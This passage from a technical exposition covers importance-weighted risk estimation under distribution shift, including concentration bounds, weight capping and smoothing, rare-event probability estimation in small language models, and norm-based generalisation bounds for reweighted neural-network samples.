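| 1% | 50 | 25 | 400 | 61 | 13 |

Without a shift, Bernstein's margin is wider because it uses d₂ = 1 to bound the variance, while the variance of a loss between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1/4. The bound is even looser for an accurate model. Cortes and colleagues also give a version in which the variance shrinks with the risk. In its extreme form, E_Q[w²g²] is at most M·R_P(f). If M is 5 and the model's risk under P is 1%, this reduces the margin from 4.2 points to about 0.65. We don't know the risk beforehand, but we can solve the inequality for it.

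For a finite class of models, the bound adds the natural logarithm of the number of models to ln(1/δ), as in the unweighted case. Choosing among a thousand models widens the Bernstein margin from 4.2 to 7.7 points when B makes up 10% of Q, and from 13 to 26 points when it makes up 1%.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on d₂ is real. It requires that M is finite, that (d₂ − 1)/M² is at least 1/n, and that the class contains a model with loss 1 on every input. Then, with probability at least 2/41², the weighted average for some model in the class misses its risk by at least

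√( (d₂ − 1)/4n ).

For 10,000 samples this is 0.7 points when B makes up 10% of Q and 2.5 points when it makes up 1%. This is because the weighted loss of the always-wrong model is w, and the average of n weights has a standard deviation of √((d₂ − 1)/n). The probability of 2/41² is only about 0.1% because of the method of proof. By the central limit theorem, when n is large, the average weight differs from 1 by at least half a standard deviation about 62% of the time. The lower bound applies to this estimator but not to every estimator. For example, dividing by the total weight instead of by n would give the always-wrong model a loss of exactly 1.

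### Gaussian weights

Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, calls the assumption of a maximum weight "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". His example is a pair of Gaussians with variance 1 whose means differ by 0.05. The weights have no maximum, as with any shifted Gaussian, but they reach 5 only at 32 standard deviations from the centre, where neither distribution will produce a sample in practice. The d₂ is 1.0025, so weighting requires almost no extra samples.

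When the Gaussians differ in width, d₂ can be infinite too. It is the integral of P(x)²/Q(x). If both are centred at zero, with standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, this ratio is proportional to

exp( −x²/σ_P² + x²/(2σ_Q²) ).

The negative term comes from P² and the positive term from dividing by Q. The integral is finite only if the negative term is larger, which requires σ_Q to exceed σ_P/√2, or about 0.71σ_P. Q can therefore be any amount wider than P, but at most 29% narrower. Moving the centres apart does not change this condition, because it only adds a term proportional to x. With equal centres, d₂ rises from 1.6 at σ_Q/σ_P = 0.75 to 2.7 at 0.72 and 5.6 at 0.71.

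Cortes and colleagues illustrate the failure with σ_Q = 1 and σ_P = 10. Samples from Q cover the middle of P thoroughly, but the most extreme of 10,000 points lies about 4 units from the centre, and about 69% of P lies further out than that. This extreme point has a weight of about 275, while points at the centre have a weight of 0.1, so which model looks best depends on a handful of extreme points.

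Their simulation uses a similar set-up in two dimensions. P is an even mixture of Gaussians centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and Q is an even mixture centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Points inside the unit circle are labelled positive and all others negative. The learner picks the line tangent to the circle with the lowest weighted error. With σ_Q/σ_P = 0.3, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points, and it varied widely over the 40 runs. With a ratio of 0.75, it converged fairly quickly. The weights are unbounded in both cases, but d₂ is finite only in the second. The result fits the theory, although two ratios are too few to show how sharp the transition at 0.71 is.

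The weighted average still converges eventually when d₂ is infinite, because the law of large numbers requires only a finite mean. Owen cites a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln w under P. For two round Gaussians in the plane with the same centre, exp(KL) is about 1.2 at a ratio of 0.75 and about 2,200 at 0.3. The different centres in the simulation probably raise both numbers. The exp(KL) estimate is only a guide to the order of magnitude in the exponent, because the corresponding guarantee at 95% confidence requires more than 6.55 × 10¹² × exp(KL) samples.

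### Uniform bounds when only d₂ is finite

Without a maximum weight, some model in a class may have an enormous weighted loss on inputs so rare that no sample contains them. Cortes and colleagues handle this by measuring each model's deviation relative to the root mean square of its weighted loss, which is at most √d₂. They write the average loss as an integral, over all thresholds t, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Whether the loss exceeds a given t is a yes-or-no question, so they can apply an existing bound for classifiers and combine the thresholds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

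R_P(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2^(5/4) · √d₂ · ( (p·ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ))/n )^(3/8).

Here p is the pseudo-dimension of the class. It is the largest number of inputs for which we can choose loss thresholds, one per input, so that for every combination of above and below, some model in the class has losses that match it. Weighting does not change p as long as no weight is zero.

The margin shrinks more slowly with the exponent 3/8 than with the usual 1/2, so halving it takes more than six times as many samples rather than four times as many. Shalizi traces the exponent to a simplification near the end of the proof, which replaces ε√(1 − ½ ln ε) with the slightly larger but simpler ε^(3/4). *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) keeps the logarithm and obtains a margin that shrinks like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, so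 a finite d₂ is enough for nearly the usual rate.

Much of that paper repairs older proofs. Vapnik had published one-sided versions of these bounds, but Cortes and colleagues found his arguments incorrect or incomplete. Greenberg and Mohri separately supplied one missing proof, that a binomial variable reaches its mean with probability above 1/4 whenever the chance of success exceeds 1/n. The 2013 results also cover other moments of the weighted loss. If a moment higher than the second is finite, the extra logarithm disappears. If only a moment of order α between 1 and 2 is finite, the rate slows to about n^(−(α−1)/α), such as 1/∛n when α is 1.5.

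The 2013 bounds have better rates than the 2010 bound, but they need many samples to become tighter than it. Suppose P is Q shifted by one standard deviation, the class has pseudo-dimension 10, and the confidence level is 95%. With 10,000 samples, the margin is 67 points for the 2010 bound, 78 for the 2013 bound that uses the second moment, and 68 for the 2013 bound that uses the third moment. With a million samples, the margins are 14, 12 and 8 points. A large network has a pseudo-dimension far above 10, which would make all three bounds vacuous at these sample sizes.

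### Underestimates and overestimates

Testing one fixed model is much easier. Because weighted losses cannot be negative, their average rarely falls far below its mean. For any y ≥ 0, e^(−y) is at most 1 − y + y²/2. Applying this to the weighted losses, as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, gives

R_P(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + √( 2d₂·ln(1/δ)/n ).

This is the Bernstein bound without the term in M, and it holds even when the weights have no maximum. With 10,000 samples and the Gaussian shifted by one standard deviation, the margin is 4.0 points at 95% confidence and 6.1 points at 99.9%.

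Overestimates are another matter. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, use Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, to show that the weighted average exceeds the true mean by at most

√( (1 − δ)·d₂/(δn) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. In the same Gaussian example this is 7.2 points at 95% confidence but 52 points at 99.9%. Metelli and colleagues work on reinforcement learning, where Q is the behaviour of an existing policy, P is that of a new policy, and g is a reward. Overestimating a reward is dangerous in the way that underestimating a loss is, so they need this direction. (They state that d₂ is finite for Gaussians when σ_P < 2σ_Q, but this is too generous. The correct condition is σ_P < √2·σ_Q.)

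Group B, which makes up one in a million scans from Q, shows how such overestimates arise. About 1% of samples of 10,000 contain at least one scan from B. Each such scan that the model gets wrong adds 5,000/10,000, or 50 points, to the estimated risk. Cantelli's limit at 99% confidence is 51 points, so it is almost exact here. In *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021) prove that there are always cases like this, so for plain importance weighting, no guarantee that uses only d₂ can improve on the 1/√δ dependence by more than a constant factor.

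### Changing the weights to reduce the variance

All these problems come from a few very large weights, which suggests replacing w with some tamer function u. The expected error is then no longer zero. It is E_Q[(w − u)·g], while the noise depends on the second moment of u instead of d₂. Cortes and colleagues propose to choose u by minimising, roughly,

E_Q|w − u| + γ·√(E_Q[u²]),

where γ sets the balance between bias and noise.

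The simplest choice is to cap the weights at some θ. For the Q with 1% of its scans in B, where the weight is 50, a cap of 10 reduces the standard deviation for 10,000 samples from 3.5 points to 0.7, but it also lowers the expected estimate from 25% to 5%. Capping helps with only 100 samples, where the best cap is about 17 and reduces the typical error from 35 points to 20. With 10,000 samples the best cap is 49, just below the uncapped weight. Finding the best cap requires knowing how often the model errs on B, which is what one is trying to find out.

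Capping always biases the estimated risk downwards, because it can only reduce weights. The reduction is at most E_Q[(w − θ)₊], the part of P's probability that capping removes. Anyone who knows w can compute this and add it to the bound.

Quantile averaging avoids that loss. It sorts the inputs by weight, divides them into groups of equal probability under Q, and gives every input the average weight of its group. With one sample per group this is ordinary importance weighting, and with a single group it is the plain average. For a Gaussian shifted by two standard deviations, d₂ is 54.6. Capping the largest 1% of the weights at their minimum, 14.2, reduces the second moment to 4.6 but drops 23% of P's probability. Averaging within 100 groups instead gives the top 1% a weight of 37.2, reduces the second moment to about 16, and keeps all of P's probability. Some bias remains if the loss varies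 with w within a group.

Cortes and colleagues compared these choices on their simulated task at σ_Q/σ_P = 0.75. Quantile averaging, with the number of groups chosen by cross-validation, converged faster than ordinary weighting. Capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. This was a single task with known weights. Cortes and colleagues expect capping to be more useful when large weights are errors in an estimate of w than when they are correct.

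Metelli and colleagues shrink the weights smoothly, replacing w with w/(1 − λ + λw) for some λ between 0 and 1. This leaves a weight of 1 unchanged and keeps every weight below 1/λ. The bias is at most λ·d₂. With the best λ, the margin for overestimates grows with √ln(1/δ) instead of 1/√δ. In the example of a Gaussian shifted by one standard deviation, the margin at 95% confidence is 8.7 points, slightly worse than Cantelli's 7.2. At 99.9% it is 13 points, compared with Cantelli's 52. The best λ depends on d₂, but Metelli and colleagues also show how to choose λ from the samples. The guarantee is then slightly weaker, holds only for large n and requires a finite third moment. Unlike capped weights, the shrunken weights have a derivative everywhere, which helps when P is being optimised by gradient descent.

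Another option is tempering, which raises the weights to a power below 1. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) recommends tempering, clipping and checking the effective sample size when a network learns the density ratio, because the second moment of the learned ratio controls the variance of the weighted loss.

Normalised weights divide by the total weight instead of by n, so the estimate is Σwᵢgᵢ/Σwᵢ. It always lies between 0 and 1, and one needs to know w only up to a constant factor. The estimate has a small bias that vanishes as n grows. According to Owen, its variance is approximately

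E_Q[w²(g − E_P g)²]/n.

For the model that errs on half of B, normalising reduces the standard deviation from 1.1 points to 0.9 when B makes up 10% of Q, and from 3.5 to 2.8 when it makes up 1%. Normalising helps here because it corrects for chance variation in the number of scans from B in the sample. For the model that errs only on A, normalising increases the standard deviation from 0.28 points to 0.49 when B makes up 10% of Q. Cortes and colleagues show that if d₂ is finite, the normalised weights are close to the ordinary ones with high probability, so the choice matters little for large samples.

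Normalising helps less with a severe mismatch. If P is Q shifted by six standard deviations, nearly all of 10,000 weights are tiny, and their average is typically about 0.02 instead of 1. Without normalising, the estimated probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to about 0.02. After normalising they add up to 1, but the largest weight typically makes up about half of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on one sample.

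## When does sampling from a different distribution improve the estimate?

Sometimes the person making the estimate can choose Q, the distribution the samples come from. A simulator can generate any inputs requested, and a hospital with a million unlabelled scans can choose which ones a radiologist labels. The weights are then known exactly, and the weighted average is unbiased for every Q that covers the inputs where g is not zero. The person making the estimate can therefore choose Q to reduce its variance.

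### The best sampling distribution

The weighted average has variance (E_Q[w²g²] − (E_P g)²)/n, and only the first term depends on Q. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so

E_Q[w²g²] ≥ (E_Q[w·|g|])² = (E_P|g|)².

The two sides are equal only if w·|g| has the same value on every input that Q produces. Since w = P/Q, this means that Q is proportional to P·|g|:

Q(x) = P(x)·|g(x)| / E_P|g|.

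The least possible variance is therefore ((E_P|g|)² − (E_P g)²)/n. It depends on E_P|g|, the average absolute value of the output under P, which is another output norm.

Plain sampling from P has variance E_P g² − (E_P g)² per sample. The best Q reduces this by E_P g² − (E_P|g|)², the variance of |g| under P. Choosing Q can remove the noise from variation in the size of g, but not the noise from changes in its sign. If g is +1 or −1 with equal probability, no Q gives a lower variance than P. If g is never negative, as with most losses, the least variance is zero, and a single weighted sample gives the exact answer. However, computing that sample's weight requires E_P|g|, which in this case is the quantity being estimated. The formula is still useful as a target for approximations.

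In the hospital example, where the model errs only on older patients, the best Q would consist only of misclassified scans, which nobody can identify before labelling them. A radiologist who knows only each patient's age group could still label 10,000 scans of older patients and halve the measured error rate, because older patients make up half of P. This gives an estimate of the 25% risk with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, which would take 30,000 scans from P to match. But the method assumes that the model makes no errors on younger patients. If it errs on 4% of them, the true risk is 27%, and the estimate will still converge to 25% however many scans of older patients the radiologist labels.

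### An event with probability one in a million

The gains are largest for rare events. Suppose an event has probability p = 10⁻⁶ under P, and let g be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. With n draws from P, the standard deviation of the estimate relative to p is √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1,000/√n. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 10⁸ draws.

If Q produces the event half the time and gives the same weight to every input that causes it, that weight must be 2p, because half of it has to equal p. The estimate is 2p times the share of draws in which the event happens. That share has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n), so the relative error is 1/√n, and 100 draws are enough for a relative error of 10%.

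Constant weights are hard to arrange, but sampling from Q can still reduce the number of draws without them. Suppose the input is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the event is a value above 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. Moving the centre of Q to 4.75 makes the event happen half the time. The weights then vary among inputs above 4.75, and an estimate with a 10% error takes about 540 draws.

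The same Q works very badly for other questions about the same input. The probability that the number is negative is 1/2, and plain sampling estimates it to within 10% in 100 draws. Under Q, only about one draw in a million is negative, and those few draws have to represent half of P. The variance formula gives about 2.5 trillion draws for the same precision. A sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain no negative numbers, so the estimate would be zero.

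The effective sample size n/d₂ does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on g. Here d₂ is about six billion, so 540 draws have an effective sample size close to zero, even though they estimate the rare event well.

Drawing half of the inputs from P and half from Q guards against large weights. The density of the mixture is at least half that of P everywhere, so no weight exceeds 2. With this mixture, the estimate for the rare event takes about 1,200 draws and the estimate for the negative numbers takes about 300.

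### Rare outputs of small language models

In practice, the inputs that cause a rare event are usually unknown. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They were interested in failures that are too rare to show up in testing but could become much more common if the input distribution changed. For example, if no input becomes more than a thousand times as likely, the probability of a failure can rise from one in a billion to at most one in a million.

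A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a particular token gets the highest logit when the input is random. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. For each distribution they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they knew from very large plain samples. Each method could use only the computation of about 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

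The best Q is P restricted to the inputs that produce the token, and sampling from it means already having found them. The two importance-sampling methods replace g, which is 0 or 1, with a smooth substitute:

Q(x) ∝ P(x)·exp(s(x)/T).

Here s scores how strongly an input favours the target token, and the temperature T sets how far Q moves from P. The two importance sampling methods in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* use different scores. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit on average, then changes the token probabilities at each position separately. This fails if, for example, the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) captures such interactions because its score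 is the target's logit on the whole input. Q then has no simple form, so MHIS samples from it using a random walk that replaces one token at a time.

Activation extrapolation estimates a rare probability without searching for inputs. It runs the model on ordinary samples from P, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits, and calculates the probability from the tail of the fitted distribution. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,000 samples would give about four billion synthetic ones. A simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a normal distribution to the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit.

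Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂ it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. (The centre's summary inverts the ratio, but that version would not reward honest estimates.) The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates x through a fitted curve of the form ax^c + b.

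Both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which beat the Gaussian baseline. That baseline was barely better than the best constant guess. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, which the centre attributes to larger models behaving less linearly and depending more on interactions between tokens. The ranking is an average over eight distributions, and results varied considerably between them. The setting was also narrow, because the tokens of each input were independent and the behaviour was a single output token.

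The fitted curve is a more serious weakness. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody has when the method is needed. They found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them, a failure the curve partly hides. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user set how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

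Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁶ is the product of six conditional probabilities of 1/10. If one could draw independent samples at each stage, 5,400 per stage, or about 32,000 in all, would give a relative error of 10%. They apply the method to a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so errors in the fit affect the estimate. The best method depends on how the loss weighs overestimates against underestimates. With a loss that treated the two about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. With a loss that penalised underestimates heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate.

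Other recent work studies whole outputs rather than single tokens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability that a small story-telling model writes a text with unusual properties, such as an extreme readability score. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues study the randomness in a model's own outputs, which can produce rare harmful answers when users query it billions of times a day.

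### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center was more interested in activation extrapolation than its 2024 ranking suggests, because searching for inputs cannot always work. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be infeasible to reverse. No practical Q would find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that hash.

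In 2025, the Alignment Research Center made outperforming random sampling its main goal. The centre's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an algorithm that reasons from a network's weights, with a short explanation of their structure, can always estimate the average output at least as well as sampling in the same time. The conjecture is not yet fully precise, because the centre has no formal definition of such reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶. Multiplying these gives 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each factor takes roughly a million samples, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take 10¹⁸. A million samples give only the order of magnitude of each factor, but wrongly assuming independence is a larger risk. If the three conditions always occurred together,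 the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

The first full result concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from Gaussian inputs and approximate how each layer transforms their distribution. They describe the distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, the covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a Gaussian. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers with polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small target error, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width. In experiments at width 256, it needed roughly a thousandth of the computation that sampling did with two hidden layers, and a tenth to a hundredth with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did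 worse than sampling.

They also estimated the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities below one in 5,695, plain sampling was worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% down to probabilities a hundred times smaller, or about two in a million, and it beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. None of these alternatives was importance sampling, so the experiment does not overturn the 2024 ranking. The savings are in arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

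The method's main limitation is that it relies on random weights. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would drop them. The centre hopes to track them with extra information gathered during training, but leaves this to future work. The method also requires a formula for P, which is available for simulated inputs but not for hospital scans.

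### Choosing points to fit a function

A chosen Q can also help with fitting a function, and here it can serve many functions at once. Suppose that we want to approximate an unknown function by a combination of m known ones, φ₁ to φₘ, by weighted least squares. Scale them so that under P each has mean square 1 and the product of any two averages 0. The fit is stable if the weighted samples nearly reproduce these averages. How many samples this takes depends on the largest value of w(x)·k(x), where

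k(x) = φ₁(x)² + … + φₘ(x)².

The average of w·k under Q equals the average of k under P, which is m, so the largest value of w·k is at least m. The largest value is exactly m when Q is proportional to P·k. Cohen and Migliorati (2017) prove in *Optimal weighted least-squares methods* that, with this Q, on the order of m·ln m samples are enough for a fit nearly as good as the best possible combination.

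For example, take polynomials of degree up to 9 on an interval, with P uniform. Then m is 10, but k reaches 100 at the ends, so the same guarantee takes ten times as many samples from P as from the best Q. The best Q samples the ends ten times as densely as P does and the middle about 0.6 times as densely, because polynomials can vary most near the ends.

This Q depends on the functions available for the fit but not on the unknown function, so we can choose it before seeing any data. A neural network has no fixed set of functions, because training changes its features. *CAS4DL* (Adcock, Cardenas and Dexter, 2022) treats the outputs of the last hidden layer as the φ's, draws new points from the resulting Q, and repeats this as training proceeds. In the paper's experiments, this method often needed substantially fewer samples than drawing from P to reach a given accuracy, especially with smooth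 activation functions. The theorem for fixed functions does not cover the whole procedure, because the features depend on earlier samples.

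## How do bounds based on a network's weights change when its samples are weighted?

Bounding the error of a network trained on n weighted samples requires a uniform bound, which holds for every network in the class. The uniform bounds of Cortes and colleagues depend on the pseudo-dimension of the class, which is far too large to give a useful bound for big networks. Norm-based bounds depend instead on the sizes of the network's weight matrices, which hold the parameters that training adjusts and are unrelated to the importance weights w(x).

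### Norms instead of counts

Counting every possible network gave a vacuous bound. Counting only the different ways the networks can label the n samples is more careful but also fails, as Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) explain in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Standard networks can fit any labels, even random ones, so the count is 2ⁿ, the same as for the class of all functions. The logarithm of this count grows as fast as n, so the bound's margin never shrinks as n increases.

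Linear predictors suggest a better measure, the length of the coefficient vector. If a model outputs a·x, where the coefficient vector a has length at most A and every input has length at most r, the generalisation gap scales as A·r/√n, whatever the number of coefficients. This is because memorising many labels requires a long coefficient vector. To output the labels +1 and −1 exactly on n perpendicular inputs of length 1, a must have length at least √n. A vector of length 10 can do this for at most 100 samples, even if it has a million coordinates.

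Rademacher complexity expresses this idea for any class of functions. Give each sample a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in the class whose outputs match the signs best. The complexity is the average of the best match:

Rad = E_σ [ max over f of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) ].

A single function has complexity 0, because its matches average out. A class that can reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity 1. For linear predictors, the best a points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ, so the match is A/n times the length of that sum. The signs are independent, so the cross terms in its squared length average to zero, leaving Σ‖xᵢ‖². Therefore

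Rad ≤ (A/n) · √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ A·r/√n.

### The bounds for deep networks

To apply this to classification, let the labels be +1 and −1 and let the sign of f(x) be the prediction. The margin y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is right by a wide gap. The ramp loss is 1 for margins of zero or less and 0 for margins of γ or more, and it falls in a straight line between them. It is never smaller than the zero-one loss. Bartlett and colleagues start from a standard result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

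R(f) ≤ average ramp loss + 2·Rad(ramp losses) + 3·√( ln(2/δ)/2n ).

By the contraction lemma, if a loss changes by at most c times the change in the output, the complexity of the losses is at most c times that of the outputs. The ramp loss has slope 1/γ, so the complexity of the ramp losses is at most Rad(f)/γ.

What remains is the complexity of the network's outputs. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, measure each weight matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let Π be the product of these norms over the L layers. For ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs max(0, z), they prove

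Rad ≤ (Π/n) · (√(2·ln 2·L) + 1) · √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²).

This bound is the linear bound with Π in place of A and an extra factor for depth. The proof peels off one layer at a time, and each layer contributes its norm and a factor of 2 from the contraction lemma. In earlier proofs, the factors of 2 multiplied to 2^L, or 1,024 for ten layers. Golowich and colleagues peel the layers inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end, which turns 2^L into L·ln 2. After tuning, the depth factor grows only as the square root of L and is 4.7 for ten layers.

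Bartlett and colleagues use the spectral norm ‖Wⱼ‖ instead, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. It never exceeds the Frobenius norm and can be much smaller. For the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, the spectral norm is 1 and the Frobenius norm is 32. Up to constants and logarithms, their complexity term is

‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · C · √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²) / (γn),

C = ( Σⱼ (‖Wⱼ − Vⱼ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wⱼ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

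Here ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows, and Vⱼ is a reference matrix chosen before seeing the data, such as zero or the identity. The factor C is needed because, as Golowich and colleagues show, a bound that uses only spectral norms must grow with the square root of the width. If the reference matrices are zero, C is at least L^(3/2).

Both bounds divide by the margin γ, and this normalisation is essential. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why a margin bound without the weight norms would be invalid. Doubling every matrix in a ten-layer ReLU network multiplies all its outputs by 1,024 without changing any predictions. The margins become 1,024 times larger, but the product of the norms grows by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

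Bartlett and colleagues tested whether this ratio tracks the difficulty of a task. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images with correct labels and with random labels. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error, but it kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth. The normalised margins were clearly smaller with random labels than with correct ones. This supports using the ratio to measure difficulty, but Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare tasks, not to certify an error rate.

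### Putting in the importance weights

The weighted bound follows in three steps from standard lemmas and the theorem of Golowich and colleagues, who consider only unweighted samples.

The weighted average of the ramp losses has mean E_P[ramp loss], which is at least the error rate under P. On sample i, the weighted loss is w(xᵢ) times steeper than the ordinary one, so its slope is w(xᵢ)/γ. The contraction lemma allows a different slope for each sample, and therefore puts w(xᵢ)/γ in front of each output:

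Rad(weighted losses) ≤ (1/γ) · E_σ [ max over f of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ·w(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ) ].

Next, suppose that the network has no biases, the constants that many networks add in each layer. For any c ≥ 0, max(0, cz) equals c·max(0, z), so multiplying the input by c multiplies the signal by c in every layer. This gives

w(x)·f(x) = f(w(x)·x).

A weighted sample is thus equivalent to an unweighted sample with a longer or shorter input. The theorem of Golowich and colleagues holds for any set of inputs, so it holds for the points w(xᵢ)·xᵢ, and √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²) becomes

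√( Σ w(xᵢ)²·‖xᵢ‖² ).

If all inputs have length r, this is r·√(Σw(xᵢ)²). The sum of the squared weights averages n·d₂, so the complexity term in the bound on the error under P is at most

(2Π·r/γ) · (√(2·ln 2·L) + 1) · √(d₂/n).

Weighting therefore increases the complexity term by a factor of √d₂. This is the same as replacing n with n/d₂, the effective sample size. In the hospital example, the factor is 1.7 when older patients make up 10% of Q and 5 when they make up 1%.

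When the inputs differ in length, the factor depends on which inputs have large weights. Suppose that older patients make up 10% of Q and that their scans, as vectors of pixel values, are twice as long as those of younger patients. The complexity term is then 2.0 times as large as with n samples from P. If the older patients' scans are instead half as long as the younger patients', the term is only 1.2 times as large.

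Biases require only a small change. If we add a coordinate that always equals 1 to the input, and each layer passes it on, the biases become ordinary matrix entries. Weighting then scales this coordinate too, and the bound uses the norms of the enlarged matrices. Replacing xᵢ with w(xᵢ)·xᵢ also works in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues for ReLU networks, apart from changes inside the logarithms.

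The factor √d₂ also appears for linear predictors. When their inputs have equal length, the complexity itself grows by a factor of √d₂, to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not remove the growth. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) proves a weighted bound for finite classes that also grows with the square root of the sum of squared weights.

### From an average to a high-confidence guarantee

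The complexity term limits the largest gap in the class on average over draws of the samples, so a guarantee for one particular draw needs a further margin. The usual proof derives this margin from how much a single sample can change the largest gap, which is at most 1/n without weights and M/n with them, where M is the largest weight. The margin is therefore the same as Hoeffding's margin for one fixed model, and it is infinite when the weights have no maximum.

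Published bounds often assume a maximum sample weight. *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression* (2024) does so for reweighted losses. *Differentially Private Domain Adaptation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2023) gives a general bound, credited to Awasthi and colleagues, that covers many ways to reweight samples. This bound includes importance weighting as a special case if the weights are bounded.

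A lemma in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) appears to avoid this condition. Its extra margin depends only on the sum of the squared weights. For M = 5, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin would be 2 percentage points instead of 6. However, the lemma requires weights that are fixed before the samples are drawn, whereas importance weights depend on which inputs are drawn. Treating the inputs as given would fix the weights, but the lemma would then cover only the randomness of the labels, and not the error from drawing too few older patients by chance.

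The weights do not have to be bounded, because a finite d₂ is enough. A user mainly needs protection against underestimates of the risk, and one weighted loss can fall below the true risk by at most 1, however large the weights are. Bousquet's inequality, a version of Bernstein's for the largest deviation in a class, requires only this one-sided limit and a finite variance, which a finite d₂ guarantees. When older patients make up 1% of Q, the extra margin falls from 61 points to about 12 if the complexity term is small compared with d₂.

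### Longer inputs under P

P may also produce longer inputs than Q, for example because a new scanner records brighter images. The output of a ReLU network without biases has length at most

‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · ‖x‖,

and along any fixed direction it grows in proportion to the input. Doubling every pixel value doubles every output. This leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it does not affect the zero-one loss. In regression it can do great damage. Suppose that a network correctly outputs 5 for some scan. If the scanner doubles the pixel values and the right answer is still 5, the network outputs 10 and its squared error is 25. If the scanner triples them, the squared error is 100.

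So the product of layer norms affects the guarantee in two ways. It limits how well the networks can fit noise, and it limits how fast an unbounded loss can grow outside the range of the samples. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, make the second role explicit for losses such as the absolute error. In a network with matrices V and W, moving the input by a distance t changes the loss by at most ‖V‖_F·‖W‖_F·t. They assume that inputs and labels have length at most 1. For n test samples that played no part in training, the gap is then on average at most

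(2/√n) · (1 + ‖V‖_F·‖W‖_F).

With both norms equal to 5 and 10,000 samples, this is 0.52. If inputs could reach length 3, the same argument would give 1.52.

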